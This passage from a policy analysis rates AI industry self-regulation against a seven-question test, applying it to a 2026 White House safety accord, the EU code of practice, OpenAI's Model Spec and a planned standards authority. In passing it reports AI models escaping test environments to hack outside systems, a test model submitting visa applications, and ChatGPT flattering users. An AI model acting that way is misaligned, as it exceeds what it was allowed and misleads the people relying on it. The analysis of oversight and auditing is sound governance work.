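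Other industries have solved this problem by letting private companies do the testing without letting manufacturers certify themselves. In the United States, accredited private laboratories test encryption products against a published standard, and a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, validates the results. Government buyers require validated products. Accredited laboratories also test medical devices, and the Food and Drug Administration accepts their results.

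Ansari's ratings don't prove that an AI industry body could never do this. Ansari was the only rater, and defined self-regulation as an arrangement without an independent certifier, so controls that need one are impossible under self-regulation almost by definition. An industry body that accredited independent laboratories would fall outside that definition. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would certify auditors, so it might become such a body.

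The technology is also unfinished. There is secure hardware that could identify a model, but the major AI services do not yet offer it to their customers. Ansari thinks the mathematical proofs and the certificates still need years of research. For now, a certifier would have to rely mostly on skilled people with access to the model. None of these methods would cover an open-weight model running on someone's own computer.

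### Which parts of the test carry over

| Question about the code | How it applies to AI | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| What do the rules cover, and who can rewrite them? | Stricter standard | Do they cover testing and internal use as well as release? |
| Which companies does it bind? | Unchanged | Who can stay outside, and who could refuse to deal with them? |
| How does anyone find a breach? | Stricter standard | Can outsiders test the model repeatedly and get internal records before the company deletes them? |
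| Who judges a breach? | Stricter standard | Can the judge call on an independent certifier with access to the model? |
| What does a breach cost? | New evidence | Has any penalty outweighed the gain from releasing a model early? |
| What law stands behind the code? | Unchanged | Which authority can act, and under what law? |
| Did conduct change? | New evidence | Did the company act differently, and did its models behave differently too? |

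## The test applied to the White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a joint commitment on AI safety, with one page of text and one of signatures. Trump and several signatories presented it as proof that the industry can police itself, so it is a natural code to test against all seven questions.

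### The text and its two names

News reports give the document two names. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) and Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All three describe the same signatories and the same four "layers" of control, so this is one document. The first name is probably its formal title and the second its public one. The White House now calls it "the Accord".

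"Super intelligence" here just means AI. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the new term.

Each company promises four things:

1. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
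2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will oversee all this, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

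Recent incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar cases.

### What the signatories and critics said

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, no one announced any means of enforcing it. The news site Semafor called it "nonbinding", in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Both descriptions can be right, because it would be wrong for a company to break its word, but the accord gives nobody the power to act if one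 does.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg each called the accord a start, though they seem to want different next steps. Amodei is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, while Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body that companies would eventually have to join. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

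Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, was more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

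### What has happened since

In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and assigned a working group on the accord to Clayton and the national cyber director. Another member is building a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

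On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised | What remains up to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whom to hire, and when the audit must finish |
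| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | How long the work will take |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether to tell the public the result |

The White House named SpaceX instead of xAI among the six companies in December. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, runs both.

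The deadlines are in a slightly odd order. A company may hire its auditor a month before there are standards to audit against, and its board committee may review compliance before the auditor has reported anything. Still, these are the first dates attached to the accord, and by February outsiders should be able to ask each company whether it has met them.

### What the accord covers and whom it binds

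The ratings below have three levels. "Strong" means someone outside the company can check or enforce the arrangement as it stands. "Partial" means an arrangement exists but the companies control a decisive part of it. "Absent" means there is nothing yet to rate.

The accord's coverage is partial. Its controls apply during training, which is an advantage over rules that start at release, because a company can't put them off until a model is ready for sale. But the accord sets no thresholds and never requires a company to pause training or withhold a model. It requires the company to fix problems but lets it decide what counts as fixed.

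It also decides which controls count as "robust". Suppose a model escapes from its test environment and reaches the internet. One company's standards might require staff to stop the test and tell the board that day, while another's might let an engineer record the escape, patch the hole and carry on. An auditor who checked each company against its own standards could pass both.

The American food pledge began in the same way, with a separate nutrition standard for each company. The food companies eventually adopted uniform standards, and the AI companies' regular meetings could lead them to do the same. But the AI companies would write those standards themselves, and no outsider would have to approve them.

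The accord also gets a partial rating for whom it binds. It covers six major companies, but not Mistral, Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer. Amazon and Microsoft were among the seven companies in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* of July 2023. Both rent out computing power on a huge scale, so the accord lacks two of the most useful potential gatekeepers.

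Nvidia could be another gatekeeper, because most AI developers depend on its chips. It could make compliance a condition of sale, subject to antitrust law. But the signatories declared only that each company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which doesn't require Nvidia to do anything about its customers.

A signatory can apparently leave the accord at any time without notice. The closest advertising case is the Network Advertising Initiative, the online privacy code that lost most of its members after the FTC stopped seeking a privacy law. The accord could lose members in the same way if a later president took less interest in it.

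### How anyone would find and judge a breach

The accord is public, unlike the government's framework for testing models, which only participating companies may see, according to Fortune (2026). But the accord's auditors and internal teams report to the company's board, and it doesn't require anyone to publish their findings. Users and competitors have no formal way to complain.

The government may learn more than the public. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned all the companies that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". The planned reporting system should make late notification easier to spot, but a company first has to notice the problem and decide to report it.

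Noticing a danger may be easier than acting on it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had employees who could see the danger but lacked authority. The accord requires companies to "empower" an internal team, but it doesn't say whether the team may delay a test or block a release.

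The accord gets a partial rating for finding breaches. The best comparison is the Canadian board on medicine promotion. None of the complaints it reported came from its own monitoring, and the public can't tell whether the monitoring found nothing or didn't work. The public will have the same problem with the AI auditors if they report only to company boards.

The auditor and the board committee will judge whether a company has breached the accord. Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays for it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the auditors' independence the deal's "giant loophole" and asks who will audit them. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the objection is sound. The 1964 cigarette code at least barred its enforcer, Robert Meyner, from owning tobacco shares, whereas the AI companies have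 promised independent auditors without defining "independent."

Even an honest auditor may struggle. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The accord relies on outsiders to examine the models, but Trump told reporters after the signing how hard it is for anyone to "get into these models".

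Directors can overrule a chief executive, which an internal team may not have the authority to do. But they are responsible for the company's commercial success, and a founder who controls most of the votes can replace them. They are a bit like the American spirits association's panel, which was less likely to find a breach when the advertiser sat on the association's board, except that directors at every AI company will be judging their own company. The rating is partial because an outside auditor makes this better than pure self-assessment.

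### Penalties and legal backing

The accord sets no penalty, so its rating on this point is "absent." It doesn't provide for a fine, expulsion or the withdrawal of a model, and a company that breaches it doesn't have to admit the breach in public. The task force's warning that it won't tolerate certain failures may worry the companies, but its leaders did not say what they would do.

The AI companies left enforcement out of the accord from the beginning. The American cigarette code ended up in much the same state, but only after the industry had dismantled its enforcement.

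The accord's legal backing barely counts as partial. It creates no new legal duty, and the signatories said only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. According to Duball, Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. The task force's charter gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. By then it will know which companies have met the January deadlines, but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

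Existing law helps a little. The companies made their promises in public, so a false claim to have kept them could be deceptive. Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he put its chairman on the task force a few days later. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could also act. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking a state computer-fraud law when one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That case is about the hack itself, and the plaintiffs would not need the accord to win it.

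Britain's advertising industry was in a similar position between the minister's warning in 1974 and 1988, when self-regulation gained legal backing. The accord is in a weaker position, though, because the industry believed the minister's threat, whereas Trump has told AI companies that he would rather not regulate them.

### Whether the companies have changed

It is too early for evidence of changed conduct, so the last rating is absent. The only progress the White House and the companies had announced by early December was a timetable.

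Meeting the timetable won't by itself provide that evidence. A company could meet every deadline without changing how it tests any model. It could form a team from people who already do this work, hire an evaluator it already uses, write down its existing practices as minimum standards and hold one board meeting. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that three companies' policies already stated an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards, so some of these steps might have been taken without the accord.

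If the companies announce full compliance in February, the claim will resemble the food industry's report of perfect compliance in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. That report could be accurate without showing much about what children saw.

Counting security incidents would be more informative, but the count could mislead. Suppose a company's models enter outside systems 20 times a year, and the company notices and discloses four of these incidents. The next year, new controls cut the total to ten, and better monitoring lets the company notice and disclose eight. Disclosed incidents would double even though actual incidents had halved. An auditor would have to estimate how many incidents the company misses, for example by secretly staging some and seeing how many its staff detect.

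### Three other codes

The table compares the accord with the EU code of practice, OpenAI's behaviour policy (the Model Spec) and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The authority's rating is based on the companies' reported plans, which may change.

| Question | White House accord | EU code of practice | OpenAI's Model Spec | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do the rules cover, and who can rewrite them? | Partial: includes training, but each company sets its own standards | Strong: independent experts wrote it and the Commission accepted it | Partial: detailed, but OpenAI can change it alone | Partial: common standards, which the founders would shape |
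| Which companies does it bind? | Partial: six companies, free to leave | Strong: companies that stay out must still obey the AI Act | Partial: OpenAI only | Partial: three founders, with Meta outside at first |
| How does anyone find a breach? | Partial: auditors need not publish | Partial: wide powers and a whistleblower tool, but few staff | Partial: anyone can test released models, but not internal ones | Partial: outside tests and incident reports |
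| Who judges a breach? | Partial: a hired auditor and the company's directors | Strong: a public authority | Absent: OpenAI judges itself | Partial: certified auditors, with mostly industry funding |
| What does a breach cost? | Absent | Strong: large fines under the Act, or withdrawal of the model | Absent: no set penalty | Absent: nothing announced |
| What law stands behind it? | Partial: mainly the law on deception | Strong: the AI Act | Partial: mainly the law on deception | Absent: no government oversight, and no promises yet to enforce |
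| Did conduct change? | Absent: too early | Absent: enforcement began in August 2026 | Partial: OpenAI withdrew a model that broke the policy | Absent: not yet launched |

The EU code rates far higher, mostly because it is backed by law. Its strong rating for penalties reflects the Commission's power to impose them, which the Commission has not yet shown it will use.

OpenAI's policy does better than the other three on the last question, even though no outsider judges or enforces it. Users could see ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, and OpenAI quickly restored the old version. The flattery was embarrassing, so OpenAI might have done this without a written policy. The episode is therefore modest evidence that visibility can partly make up for weak enforcement.

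The accord and the planned authority would work better together. The accord obliges six companies to hire auditors but has no common standard for the audits. The authority would write such a standard and certify the auditors, but so far only three companies back it. If Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to use auditors that the authority had certified, the accord's ratings for coverage and judgement would both be more secure.

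### The change that would help most

The most useful change would be to require each auditor to publish its findings by a fixed date, together with the company standards it used.

Under the accord as signed, even a perfect auditor might not deter anyone. Take the earlier example of a company that gains $200 million by skipping a safety test. If the auditor notices but tells only the board, and the board does nothing, the company keeps the whole gain unless the news leaks. With a 10% chance of a leak, only damage above $4 billion would deter it. If the auditor always published, and the public still had a 50% chance of taking the matter seriously, the damage would only have to exceed $400 million:

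1.00 × 0.50 × $400 million = $200 million

Publication would improve several ratings. The rating for finding breaches would rise from partial to strong, and the rating for their consequences would rise from absent to partial, because bad publicity would become much more likely. State attorneys general could compare a company's claims with its auditor's report. After two or three annual reports, researchers could begin to measure whether conduct had changed. Publication also helped America's National Advertising Division win over sceptics in the 1970s.

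A federal law with large fines would probably do more, but Trump opposes one and Congress can't agree on what it should be. A law that merely copied the accord would still leave each company to write its own standards, as California's law does. Publication doesn't need a vote in Congress, and any of the six companies could begin without the others.

Companies would object that a full report might help thieves and hackers. That is a fair reason to leave out technical details, as long as the auditor, not the company, decides what to omit and confirms that the omissions don't alter its conclusions.

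More seriously, publication would make a lenient auditor more valuable to the company that hires it. The ratings for judgement would stay partial until someone other than the company chose the auditors. But if a company dismissed its auditor after a critical report, people who had read the report could draw their own conclusions.
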